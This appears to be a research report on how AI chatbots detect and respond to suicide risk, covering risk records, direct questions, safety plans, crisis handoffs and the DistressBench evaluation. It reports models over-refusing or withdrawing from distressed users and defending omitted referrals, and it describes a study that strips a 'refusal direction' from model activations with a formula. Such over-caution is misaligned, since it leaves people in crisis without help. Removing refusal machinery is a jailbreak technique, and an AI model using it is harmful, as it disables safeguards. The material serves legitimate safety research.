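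OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives absolute scores for a different test, which ran without the product's other safeguards. In simulated self-harm conversations designed to be difficult, 85% of GPT-5.5 Instant's replies complied with OpenAI's policy after its May update and 97% after its June update. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that replaced it in August, scored 90%. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried the new model with real users, but the lower test score shows that a safety gain in one model may not carry over to the next.

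The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score is more worrying, because if a user says that her flatmate is suicidal and the summary records that the user is, every later conversation that uses the summary will start from that error. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, so the summaries don't seem to make ordinary conversations worse.

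### Ash and its audit

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two safeguards in Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. The chatbot was trained to recognise risk and offer crisis resources. Separately, a filter designed to miss as little as possible reads the user's messages, and a slower language model checks what it flags. If that model confirms a risk of suicide, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns or until the session ends.

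The five-turn limit is a simple way to lower an alert. It prevents one remark from affecting the whole conversation, but it depends on the number of messages, not the person's condition. Someone who types quickly could use up five turns in a few minutes. Closing the app also ends the heightened monitoring, even if the person comes back an hour later in the same state.

One safeguard sometimes catches what the other misses. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for suicidal thoughts and their urgency. When the user later wrote only in the code, the separate classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot recognised their meaning and offered crisis resources.

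Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Another language model, the judge, checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the live classifier had not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
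| Readings out of four needed for a flag | 1 | 3 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the live classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The team raised the threshold in December because the September rule produced more false flags than the psychologists could keep up with. The share of reviewed conversations that were real cases rose from 16% to 51%. The live classifier had missed 80 confirmed cases across the two months. Nobody checked its 456 detections, but even if all of them were correct, it missed at least 15% of the cases in this group. The chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases, which supports having two safeguards.

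To check whether the judge had missed any cases, psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones it had flagged. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The judge had flagged all six, along with five others, so 6 of its 11 flags were correct, a PPV of 54.5%. With so few cases, the true PPV could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. This PPV is for the auditing judge, not the classifier that triggers the banner.

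All six users had received crisis resources. From this, Stamatis and colleagues calculate that Ash fails to provide them in at most 0.5% of conversations. But only 1% of the sample contained any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% of all conversations would mean missing half the people who needed help. Six successes out of six make a failure rate that high unlikely, but Ash could still be missing a third of people at risk, since it would then succeed six times in a row about 9% of the time. The audit also counts a case as a success once the user has seen crisis resources, and doesn't show whether anyone used them or what happened afterwards.

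Four of the six researchers, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI. They report their failures in some detail, and few companies have published anything comparable about real conversations. An outside team with the same data could still reach different conclusions, particularly about the ambiguous cases.

### Privacy and the harm of a lasting label

A risk record contains very sensitive information, and the person it describes may not know it exists. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how users can see, correct and delete the memories used for personalization. Turning Memory off doesn't stop ChatGPT from using limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT may also do this in temporary chats, which otherwise create no memories. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* also states that these safety uses continue when Memory is off. Neither page describes a way to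 read, correct or delete a safety summary.

OpenAI's help pages also don't explain whether deleting a chat deletes the safety summary that came from it. *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, with exceptions such as security and legal obligations. Ordinary saved memories remain after a chat is deleted, so users have no reason to assume that its safety summary is removed.

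Users should know that the record exists, because the user is usually the only one who can spot that it has attributed the flatmate's crisis to her. However, a person planning to die could delete the record first, and a violent partner who picks up an unlocked phone could read it. These risks may justify limiting the user's control over some of the record, and they are reasons to think carefully about how to show it, for instance by letting people ask what it contains and dispute it.

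The record can also affect a user after the crisis has passed. A student who had one terrible night in March may find in June that the chatbot hedges its answers about medicines for a pharmacology exam, or asks about her safety whenever she mentions being tired. If she works out why, she may regret being honest and say less in another crisis, which would make her risk harder to detect. No study has measured how often this happens. A stored risk label could do more damage if it reached an employer, an insurer or a court in a custody dispute.

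Akpinar and colleagues recommend encrypting detection results, restricting access to them and deleting them once they have served their purpose. They also warn against using the results to judge individual users, which their system can avoid because it scores only the chatbot's replies. A self-harm tracker has to judge individual users because its purpose is to respond to a particular person, so short retention and limited access are more important.

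An entry in the record that says only "high suicide risk" would make a later model cautious without explaining why or when to stop. A better entry would include the date it was written and an expiry date, quote what the woman wrote about her family, and note that when the chatbot asked, she said she had no thoughts of killing herself and was seeing her sister on Saturday. A model that reads the entry a week later can then ask how the visit went.

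## Ask directly and stay in the conversation

A risk record is of little use unless the chatbot acts on it, and the first step is usually to ask the user about suicide. But many people fear that asking could put the idea into someone's head. In a survey of 103 family doctors in England, a third believed that such questions could bring on thoughts of self-harm, according to Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* If those doctors were right, a chatbot that asked every user who seemed at risk could harm a great many people.

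### Whether asking does harm

The clearest test took place in six high schools in New York State. Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*, randomly assigned classes to a survey with questions about suicide (1,172 students) or one without them (1,170 students). Two days later, 4.7% of the first group and 3.9% of the second reported suicidal thoughts, a difference that could easily be chance. Distress was about the same in both groups. A trial of this size can't rule out a rise of a percentage point or two, but there was no sign of harm even among the students most at risk. Students who had attempted suicide before appeared less suicidal if their survey had included the questions.

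Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 papers and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts in any of them. They also suggest that talking about suicide may reduce such thoughts, but the evidence for this is weaker. They report that the students in the school trial were less distressed after answering the suicide questions, but only the depressed students were. Some of the 13 papers also tested telephone counselling or a school prevention programme, which involve much more than asking about suicide.

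Later meta-analyses agree that asking about suicide does no detectable harm on average. DeCou and Schumann (2018), in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, found no significant harm across 13 articles. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, found a small drop in suicidal thoughts, about an eighth of a standard deviation. But people who join a study while suicidal often improve anyway, so a drop during the study may have little to do with the questions. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who had answered such questions with people who hadn't, and found no significant effect in either direction. They say more trials with a low risk of bias are needed to settle the matter.

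The main benefit of asking directly is probably the information in the answer. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* (2026) describes a model that used what people wrote about themselves to estimate how much help they needed. The model missed suicidal thoughts in particular, and it did significantly better once the researchers added an explicit question about them.

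### Repeated questions, from a machine

A companion might ask the same person every evening for months, but most of this research covers one question or a handful. The closest evidence comes from smartphone surveys. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023) surveyed 82 adults with suicidal thoughts four times a day for three weeks. The participants' mood ratings didn't worsen, and 69% later called the experience positive, but 22% said it had worsened their mood and 18% said it had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts, whom a chatbot would ask most often, were more likely to report these effects.

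The participants had also agreed to the questions, knew when to expect them, and had each made a safety plan with a researcher beforehand. A chatbot's question may come without warning, while the user is working on something unrelated, such as a spreadsheet. None of these studies tested unexpected questions, so they support asking when there is a reason to, but give much weaker support for asking every user daily.

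How an assistant responds to an honest answer also matters. *Intervening on High-Risk Responses During Ecological Momentary Assessment of Suicidal Thoughts* (Bentley, Millner and colleagues, 2023) followed 434 adults and adolescents recruited during hospital visits for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. If someone rated their suicidal intent above a set level, the app showed automatic messages and the research team telephoned. After seeing the messages, adolescents were more likely than adults to go back and lower their rating below that level. They may have corrected a slip, felt better, or wanted to avoid the call, and the study can't separate these explanations. Participants kept answering the surveys at the same rate. Still, if an assistant shows the same hotline banner after every "yes", some users will presumably learn to say no.

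### Wording the question

Little research covers how to phrase the question, as McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017) note in *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* Common sense rules out some phrasings. "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" shows which answer the speaker wants. "Are you safe?" is too vague, because a person who plans to die on Friday can truthfully say yes on Tuesday.

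The question "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" is hard to misunderstand. People accept it more easily when the chatbot explains what prompted it, preferably by quoting what they said. Asking one question at a time works best in text, since people who are asked three at once tend to answer the easiest and skip the others. If the person says they are suicidal, the chatbot should ask about preparations as well as plans.

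### What good helpers do next

Crisis-line research gives some guidance on how to respond when someone answers "yes". Mishara and colleagues (2007) had observers listen to 2,611 calls to 14 helplines. In the crisis calls, empathy, respect, a supportive approach and working through the problem together were all associated with better outcomes, but active listening (reflecting and restating what the caller says) was not. An earlier study by Mishara and Daigle had supported active listening.

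In *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises*, Cox, Wojcik and colleagues (2021) suggest that the two findings conflict because the right approach changes as a conversation goes on. They coded every counsellor message in 269 online chats with suicidal adults as either listening or problem-solving. In the 202 chats that ended with the person clearly better, counsellors mostly listened at first and moved steadily towards problem-solving. In the other 67, counsellors started the same way but turned back to listening around the middle.

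That could mean that the counsellors gave up on solutions too early, but it could equally mean that the person had rejected every suggestion, so the counsellor could only listen. Over whole chats the mix hardly differed, at 63% listening in the successful chats and 67% in the others. For a chatbot, the order is the useful part. Coping tips come too soon if they are the reply to someone's first disclosure, and sympathy alone probably isn't enough forty messages later.

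Training helpers can improve results. Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST) is a workshop for people who may encounter someone suicidal. In a trial, American crisis centres received the training at different times, so researchers could compare trained and untrained counsellors. Gould, Cross and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training*, monitored 1,507 calls to 17 centres. Callers who spoke to trained counsellors were more likely to seem less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end. The improvement was associated with counsellors exploring the caller's reasons for living and the friends or relatives who could help. But according to SPRC's *ASIST’s Impact on Crisis Center Counselors*, trained counsellors were no more likely to show empathy or assess risk thoroughly, and both groups too often failed to ask about plans and past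 attempts.

Even a conversation with a good helper often leaves suicidal urgency unchanged. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* cites a study by Mishara and colleagues in which urgency fell in 16% of helpline users, stayed the same in 76% and rose in 8%. A chatbot that treats three kind replies as enough to make the user feel better will often stop too early.

### Making a safety plan

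A safety plan is a short written list, in the person's own words, of what to do when suicidal thoughts return. The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown designed it so that the person can work down the list until something helps:

1. Signs that a crisis is starting, such as a particular thought or two nights without sleep.
2. Things the person can do alone to get through the next while, such as taking a shower or walking the dog.
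3. People and places that offer company and distraction, without any need to mention suicide.
4. Friends or relatives whom the person could ask for help.
5. Professionals and crisis services, with their numbers.
6. Ways to make the surroundings safer, by putting distance between the person and anything they might use to hurt themselves.

Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for American veterans. At some of these hospitals, staff made a safety plan with each patient and telephoned at least twice after the patient went home. Over the next six months, 3.0% of those patients showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% at the hospitals that gave usual care. The study didn't randomise patients or hospitals, so the groups may have differed in other ways. It also can't separate the benefit of the plan from that of the phone calls.

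A chatbot can help to write such a plan, and typing may suit some people better than filling in a form in person. It should ask for each item rather than supply it, because "call a friend" is useless to someone who can't think which friend. If the person can't name anyone for steps 3 and 4, the chatbot should treat that as important information and not offer itself as the contact. The person also needs a copy of the plan outside the app. Bentley and colleagues cite reviews which found that safety plans and follow-up contacts can prevent suicide attempts, but they knew of no research on delivering them at the moment someone reports suicidal thoughts, as a chatbot would.

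### How chatbots withdraw

Some chatbots become less open as the person discloses more, the reverse of what helpers learn to do. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model released that year. Each client made seven statements, each revealing one more risk factor, such as hopelessness, a past attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The therapists put the statements into their own words and checked each reply for five things clinicians would expect.

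The model nearly always expressed empathy and told the client to seek support, but only 14% of its replies invited the client to say more. It was about a sixth as likely to offer that invitation after the seventh statement as after the first, even though it became more likely to name the risk over the same seven turns. Judd and colleagues worry that someone who has confided in a chatbot could feel dismissed or stigmatised, and then not seek help elsewhere.

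The study covers one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors. It had no comparison conversation about a harmless topic, and each new turn added a risk factor. The model may therefore have been reacting to the growing risk, or its invitations may become less frequent in any long conversation.

In a more recent study, *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of models. They gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts about suicide or self-harm. They tested four versions of the prompt: with a label describing the post's suicidal or self-harm content, with a response protocol written with clinicians, with both, and with neither. Another model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each reply refused to engage and whether it contained any of 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information.

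Most of the models rarely refused when given neither the label nor the protocol. The exceptions were small or older models, mainly Phi-4-mini, which failed to engage with 21% to 28% of posts, and Llama-3.1-8B, with 9% to 19%. Faulty replies were far more common than refusals. On posts from Reddit's suicide forum, the share of replies with at least one fault ranged from 18% (Gemini-3.8-Flash) to 64% (MedGemma-1.5-4B). The fault was usually inattention to what the person had written.

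### Why removing refusals isn't enough

Goel and colleagues then asked whether models refuse suicidal people through the same internal process that makes them refuse other requests, such as for help with a crime. As a model reads text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists separately for ordinary harmful requests and for harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a "refusal direction", and a model is more likely to refuse when its list for a text lies further along that direction.

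This direction also predicted which suicidal posts Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B would refuse. To test whether it caused the refusals, the researchers removed it while the model was running:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Here h is the model's internal state and u is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The term h · u measures how far the state lies along that direction, and the formula subtracts that amount. Removing the refusal direction almost eliminated outright refusals of suicidal posts in both models, whereas removing a random direction made little difference. So in these two models, a mechanism that blocks harmful requests also contributes to turning away people in distress.

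But the replies got worse. On a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many refusals, the share of Phi-4-mini's replies with a fault rose from 45% to 71%, and the share that named the suicide risk fell from 50% to 38%. Llama-3.1-8B changed similarly. Telling the models what a post was about didn't reliably help either. On the Reddit posts, this made faults more common in four of the eight models and significantly less common in none.

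The clinicians' protocol worked much better. On its own, it cut faulty replies on the Reddit posts to between 2% and 5% in every model and also reduced refusals. When the researchers put the refusal signal back into Phi-4-mini while it was following the protocol, refusals rose again, but only 4% of replies were faulty. Most of the protocol's benefit therefore came from telling the model what to do once it engaged.

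The protocol sorts posts into three levels of concern. At the highest level, the reply should express concern, acknowledge the person's distress, point to emergency and crisis services, encourage contact with someone trusted, and ask whether the person is safe now. At the middle level, the reply should also ask directly about suicidal thoughts. At the lowest, it should help with what the person asked and not mention suicide. Without a label, a model using the protocol has to choose the level itself, which may be why Gemini's replies to short posts from X hardly improved until it also received the label.

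These results cover only single replies, which limits what they can show about staying in a conversation. At the highest level, the reply is supposed to be "a brief safety bridge to real human help, not counselling" in under about 150 words. A short, scripted reply has fewer chances to go wrong, so some of the improvement may come from saying less. The same script would also become repetitive within a few messages. A model judged the replies, so the results don't show whether people in crisis would have found them helpful.

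### Refuse the information and keep talking to the person

A chatbot should never give someone information that would help them hurt themselves. Goel and colleagues argue that it needn't also refuse to discuss the distress around the request, but many refusals cover both.

Suppose a man writes that he can't do this any more and asks which way of dying would be quickest. A reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that. Please contact a crisis line" withholds the information, but it also ends the conversation just after he has said how bad things are. A better reply might be: "I won't help with that, because I don't want you to die. You said you can't do this any more, and I'd like to understand what's happened. Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight?"

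The refusal takes one sentence and gives an honest reason. It doesn't describe what the chatbot is leaving out, since even that could be a hint. The rest of the reply goes back to what he said first and asks the question that matters most for the next few hours. If his answer suggests that he needs a person quickly, the chatbot should start helping him reach one. If he repeats the request and calls it research or a story, the chatbot should still refuse and still show interest in how he is.

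### When to return to the subject

Persistence means staying engaged after a disclosure and returning to the subject of safety once the person has moved on. People change the subject because they feel better, are embarrassed, or have said as much as they can manage for now. No study has tested how often a chatbot should raise safety again, so the rules below are proposals, based partly on survey evidence that intent can follow a wish to die within hours.

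| What the person has said | When to raise safety again | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because they ignored the question | Once, after helping with the new request | Silence isn't an answer |
| "No", with nothing else worrying | Only if something new comes up | Repeating the question suggests disbelief |
| They wish they were dead, but don't intend to act | Before the conversation ends, after two or three more hours of chat, and in the next conversation | Intent may follow the wish |
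| They intend to act, or have made preparations | In each reply until their immediate safety is clear, then again within the hour | Intent can change quickly |
| "Stop asking" | Only after a new sign of danger | Pressing on may cost the chatbot their honesty |

The chatbot should still answer ordinary questions in the meantime. If it withholds help with a cover letter until the person discusses suicide, people will say whatever gets them the help. The chatbot can sometimes return to the subject without asking a question, for example by saying "I'm still thinking about what you told me earlier," which the person is free to ignore.

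"Stop asking" is often a reasonable request, especially if the chatbot has asked three times in ten minutes. The chatbot should agree, briefly explain why it asked, and say that it will ask again if the person says something that suggests danger. It can keep checking its own replies more strictly without mentioning it. The exception is when someone says they are about to act, because their request not to talk about it doesn't remove the danger. The chatbot can still change its approach, for example by asking whether someone could come and sit with them.

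Some companions can send a message first, so they can follow up the next day. That message should read like any other, because a parent or partner may see it on the user's lock screen.

### A worked conversation

After making her two worrying remarks, the woman from the earlier example asks for help with the cat instructions. The chatbot writes them, then says that she may just be going away, but that it is concerned about her earlier remarks about her family and her plans. It asks, "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" The chatbot helps first so that the help doesn't depend on her answer, and it mentions her remarks to show her that the question isn't automatic.

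She replies, "Sometimes, I suppose. Can you put the feeding times in a table?" She has disclosed something and immediately changed the subject. The chatbot first thanks her for telling it and asks whether tonight is one of those times, because sending only the table would suggest that what she said didn't matter. It includes the table in the same message so that she isn't punished for answering.

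She says it is, but that she wouldn't do anything. The chatbot doesn't argue, but asks whether she has done anything to prepare, apart from the notes, because someone can honestly have no plan and still have begun to get ready. She says no, and that the notes are for a hospital appointment she's been dreading.

Now that there is a problem to talk about, the chatbot listens before trying to solve it. It asks what she is most afraid of and lets her explain over several messages. Then it asks who knows about the appointment. Nobody does, so it offers to help her write to her sister, who is already looking after the cat. Her sister could go in step 4 of a safety plan, and they can start with that one line. The chatbot also gives her the number of a crisis line in case the night gets worse.

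After sending the message to her sister, she writes, "Please stop asking if I'm OK, it makes me feel like a patient." The chatbot agrees to stop, explains that it asked because of what she'd said about her family, and says it would ask again if she told it things had got worse. They go back to talking about the cat. As she leaves, it says it hopes her sister writes back soon. It doesn't ask again whether she is safe, because she has answered and nothing has changed since. Next time, it can start by asking how the appointment went.

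### Whether staying makes people depend on the chatbot

All this advice could lead someone to take every crisis to a chatbot, which never gets tired, remembers details of their life, and asks for nothing in return. Judd and colleagues count an invitation to keep talking as good practice, and in a single crisis it usually is. But a chatbot that says "I'm always here for you" every night for a year could help someone avoid ever telling another person about their crises.

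There is some evidence that this happens. In a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of conversation, not different amounts of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round. The Raine family's complaint alleges that ChatGPT discouraged their son from letting his family see his distress. Some people also call crisis lines again and again, but most lines are set up for a few short contacts during an emergency, which isn't what these callers need.

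However, many people who confide in a chatbot wouldn't otherwise have told anyone that night. Stigma and the fear of being hospitalized against their will keep people away from human help, and a chatbot can seem to carry neither risk. When Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion Replika, 3% said that it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts or had ended those thoughts. These benefits were self-reported, the study had no comparison group, and students whom the app had failed were less likely to be in the survey. Still, a rule that ended those conversations after twenty minutes to prevent dependence would be hard to justify.

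A chatbot should stay in the conversation during a crisis, when withdrawing is most dangerous. The risk of dependence builds over weeks, so the chatbot can address it on calmer days by asking more about the other people in the user's life. It should never claim to understand the user better than those people do or suggest keeping a secret from them. This will be difficult for a company that counts long conversations as a success, because a good outcome may be a user who writes less often.

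The risk record can also help here if it notes who else knows. When someone has talked to a chatbot about suicide for a month and told nobody else, the chatbot should gently point that out and ask what has made it hard to tell anyone.

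## Hand off to a person or a crisis service

When someone needs more help than a chatbot can give, the chatbot should connect them with a friend, a relative or a service. Many chatbots do this by displaying a phone number, which leaves almost all the work to the person in crisis.

### What each kind of handoff asks of someone

| Form | What the person has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A displayed number | Leave the chat, dial, wait, and explain everything again out loud | They read it and do nothing |
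| One-tap call or chat | Press a button, wait, and explain everything again | A long queue, or someone in the next room who might overhear |
| Help with a message to a friend | Choose someone and risk their reaction | The friend is asleep, or doesn't realise it's urgent |
| A warm transfer | Agree to it and stay in the conversation | No service has arranged to accept the transfer |
| A follow-up afterwards | Read a message, and answer if they want to | They have deleted the app, or someone else sees the message |

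A handoff is warm when the first helper stays until the person has made contact. A full warm transfer requires an agreement with a crisis service, and the user's permission before the chatbot passes on anything they have said. Without such an agreement, a chatbot can still keep talking while the person waits for an answer, and write two sentences for them to paste or read out so that they don't have to work out what to say to a stranger.

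Drafting a message to a friend helps because the first line is often the hardest to write. "I'm having a bad night, can you ring me?" is easier to send than a full explanation. But if the person may act tonight, the message should say that they are thinking about suicide, because otherwise the friend may not call until morning.

### Whether people use the services they see

Even people who can easily find a helpline's number often don't contact it. About 3,800 people a month complete the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's anonymous online test, which checks how severe their suicidal thoughts are. Van der Burgt reports in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that 70% score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

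*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether answering people's objections would help. It studied users of Koko, an app where people post about their troubles and other users reply. Software and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and Koko showed all of them a list of crisis services. It also required about half of them, selected at random when they joined, to say how likely they were to use the services. Only 21.8% answered "very likely".

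Koko's bot then asked the others what put them off. The most common answers were that they just wanted to chat (53%), didn't want anyone to call the police (43%), or found their thoughts too intense (31%). Less common answers were that they didn't trust professionals (20%) or had no phone (14%). The bot acknowledged each concern and answered it in a few sentences. For example, it told people who feared the police that fewer than 1% of calls lead to an emergency visit.

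At follow-up, typically 11 hours later, 48.9% of this group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of those who had seen only the list. That is one extra user for every 11 people. But only 41% of participants answered the follow-up survey. If none of the others used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra user for every 23 people.

The outcome is also self-reported. Some users had told Koko that it had flagged them by mistake, but 41% of those users who answered the survey said they had used a crisis service, about the same as everyone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues think some of them had been hiding a crisis. Some people may also have said yes without having contacted anyone, which would make the figures for both groups too high. One of the three researchers co-founded Koko.

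The trial can't separate the effect of the answers from the effect of asking people whether they would use the services. Still, the procedure needs almost no resources. Among people who received it, 18.5% reported using a text line and only 5.2% a suicide hotline, so a chatbot should offer a way to write as well as a number to call. Of those who had said they were unlikely to use a service, 43% later reported using one, so a first refusal is often not final.

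The researchers left out one common objection, that the person wasn't really in danger and could handle it alone. A bot with prepared answers had no way to check whether that was true, and contradicting the person might have discouraged them. A chatbot that can hold a conversation could ask how they would handle it alone tonight.

### What happens once someone makes contact

The evidence that crisis lines prevent deaths is weak. Most studies compare suicide rates in areas with and without crisis services, or in one area before and after a service opened (*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, 2014). Areas that set up crisis lines may differ in other ways, and suicide rates change for many reasons. The evidence on distress is better, since callers tend to be less suicidal by the end of a call. But Mishara and colleagues found that urgency stayed the same for about three quarters of helpline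 users, so a chatbot shouldn't assume the danger has passed when a call ends.

Some people referred to a crisis service never get through. Someone who gives up after fifteen minutes in a queue may conclude that nobody wants to talk to them, while the chatbot's log shows a successful referral. The chatbot can detect this only by asking whether they reached anyone.

Contact after the crisis seems to help too. In the study of veterans by Stanley and colleagues, staff telephoned patients after they went home, and those patients showed less suicidal behaviour, though they also received a safety plan. Some health services also send caring messages, short notes that wish the person well and ask for nothing in return. A chatbot could easily send such notes, but it is unclear whether they would have the same effect as notes from a hospital. A caring message from a chatbot can also look like marketing,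 because the company usually benefits when people return to the app.

Washington State's new companion law restricts techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, including prompting them to come back for emotional support. A chatbot could probably still ask a 15-year-old whether she reached the crisis line, but telling her "I'm here whenever you need me" is riskier.

### DistressBench: recognising a crisis and acting on it

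The largest test of how models make these referrals is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that the data company Scale AI published in October 2026. It evaluated 25 models on 718 conversations in English. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages, which cover 23 situations such as suicide planning, self-injury, psychosis and grief. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others.

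Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 things that a good reply should do, each with a weight from 1 to 20. A language model drafted most of the checklists, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added many more. A model's score is the total weight of the items it meets divided by the total weight of all the items. Suppose a checklist has only two items, giving the number of the US crisis line (weight 18) and acknowledging the person's pain without agreeing that things are hopeless (weight 12). A reply that met only the second item would score 12 out of 30, or 40%.

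Three language models judged the replies by majority vote. On a sample, they agreed with clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, the median model 71.4%, and the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, 41.2%. Models were good at avoiding mistakes. The median model met 98.2% of the items about not moralising and 94.5% of those about avoiding harmful content, but only 70.3% of those about crisis resources and 46.0% of those about practical steps to calm the situation. Models scored almost the same with people who were only thinking about harm as with people already acting on it, although the second group needs a faster and firmer handoff.

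In the paper's results, models often recognised a crisis without fully acting on it. In the 36,337 scored conversations where models met every recognition item, they missed at least one item about resources 35.3% of the time. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

A conversation could fall into this gap by missing just one particular service or safety step. Rein and colleagues examined a random 200 of the conversations in the gap and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency services. In 8%, the model offered nothing adequate to the risk, including the 5.5% in which it offered no route at all. Since 5.5% of 35.3% is about 2%, roughly one in 50 of the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis gave the user no route to a person. This estimate excludes conversations in which the model missed the crisis,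 where the rate may well be higher.

#### Longer conversations

Models scored 68.5% on conversations with several user messages and 74.2% on those with one. The gap could mean that their replies get worse as a conversation continues, or only that the longer conversations are harder or have more demanding checklists.

The results also depend on the scoring rule, under which the judges gave credit only for the final reply. In 21% of the longer conversations examined, the model had offered a route to help earlier and didn't repeat it at the end. Rein and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that users experience the reply they receive. But a user can scroll up, and penalising a chatbot for not repeating a helpline number encourages it to repeat the number every time. Clinicians' grades matched the final-reply rule better than the alternative, but the researchers had told them to grade the final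 reply.

Rein and colleagues tried to measure decline directly by asking three clinicians to rate 492 of the chatbots' messages as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and to say whether they would send them. The clinicians agreed little more often than they would have by chance. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for whether to send the message, compared with 0.64 for checklist items such as whether a reply contains a crisis number. The team therefore withdrew the measure, so the benchmark can't show at what point a conversation starts to go wrong.

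In a separate set of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, testers deliberately pushed Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite towards bad behaviour. Eighteen conversations contained at least one violation, most often excessive agreement with the user. These results show what can happen under pressure, but not how often it happens to ordinary users.

#### Why models leave things out

Models often leave out referrals they could have given. Rein and colleagues showed 22 models their own replies beside better ones that met a checklist item the originals had missed. For items that made up 85% of the weighted points lost, the model could identify the reply that met the item when told what to look for, but didn't rate it as the better message. When the missed item was about resources, 39% of the models' explanations explicitly defended leaving it out. The models may sometimes have been right,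 since a clinician's checklist isn't the only reasonable way to help someone. Either way, teaching models more about crisis services probably won't eliminate these omissions unless developers also decide when a model should mention those services.

Longer replies tended to score higher, which is a poor incentive because someone in crisis may stop reading before they reach a phone number near the end. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh.

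Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34% in the "escalation pattern" category and under 1% for suicide planning. For the later Fable 5.1, the overall rate was 1.7%. The empty replies seemed to come from a filter, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model. The consumer app may behave differently.

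### How referrals go wrong

*AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes a test from late 2024 in which ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated hotline number instead of 988, the current US crisis line. DistressBench would not catch a similar mistake outside the US, because its checklists assume American services. A model could score well and still give a user in Leeds a number that doesn't work from Britain. If a user's country is unclear, the chatbot should ask, and the company should regularly check every number on its list.

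If a man writes that he can't see the point any more and the assistant replies with only a hotline number, he may feel dismissed before anyone has found out what he meant. But someone who may act within minutes needs the number immediately. For people between these extremes, no trial has compared early with late referral, so the case for listening first rests mainly on crisis-line practice.

A user learns nothing new from seeing the same banner again. When a chatbot refers someone a second time, it should ask whether they tried the service and what happened. It also shouldn't use the referral to end the conversation, since over half of the reluctant Koko users said they just wanted to chat. It can instead make the referral and say it will keep talking while they get in touch.

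The hardest case is someone who writes, "I rang them last month. I was on hold for ages and then he read me a script. I'm not doing it again." Giving the number again would ignore what they said. The chatbot should accept their account, ask what would have helped, and offer something different, such as a text service, a friend who could come over, or an urgent appointment with a doctor who knows them. The person may be willing to try the line again later, but the chatbot shouldn't make its help depend on that.

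### What the law requires

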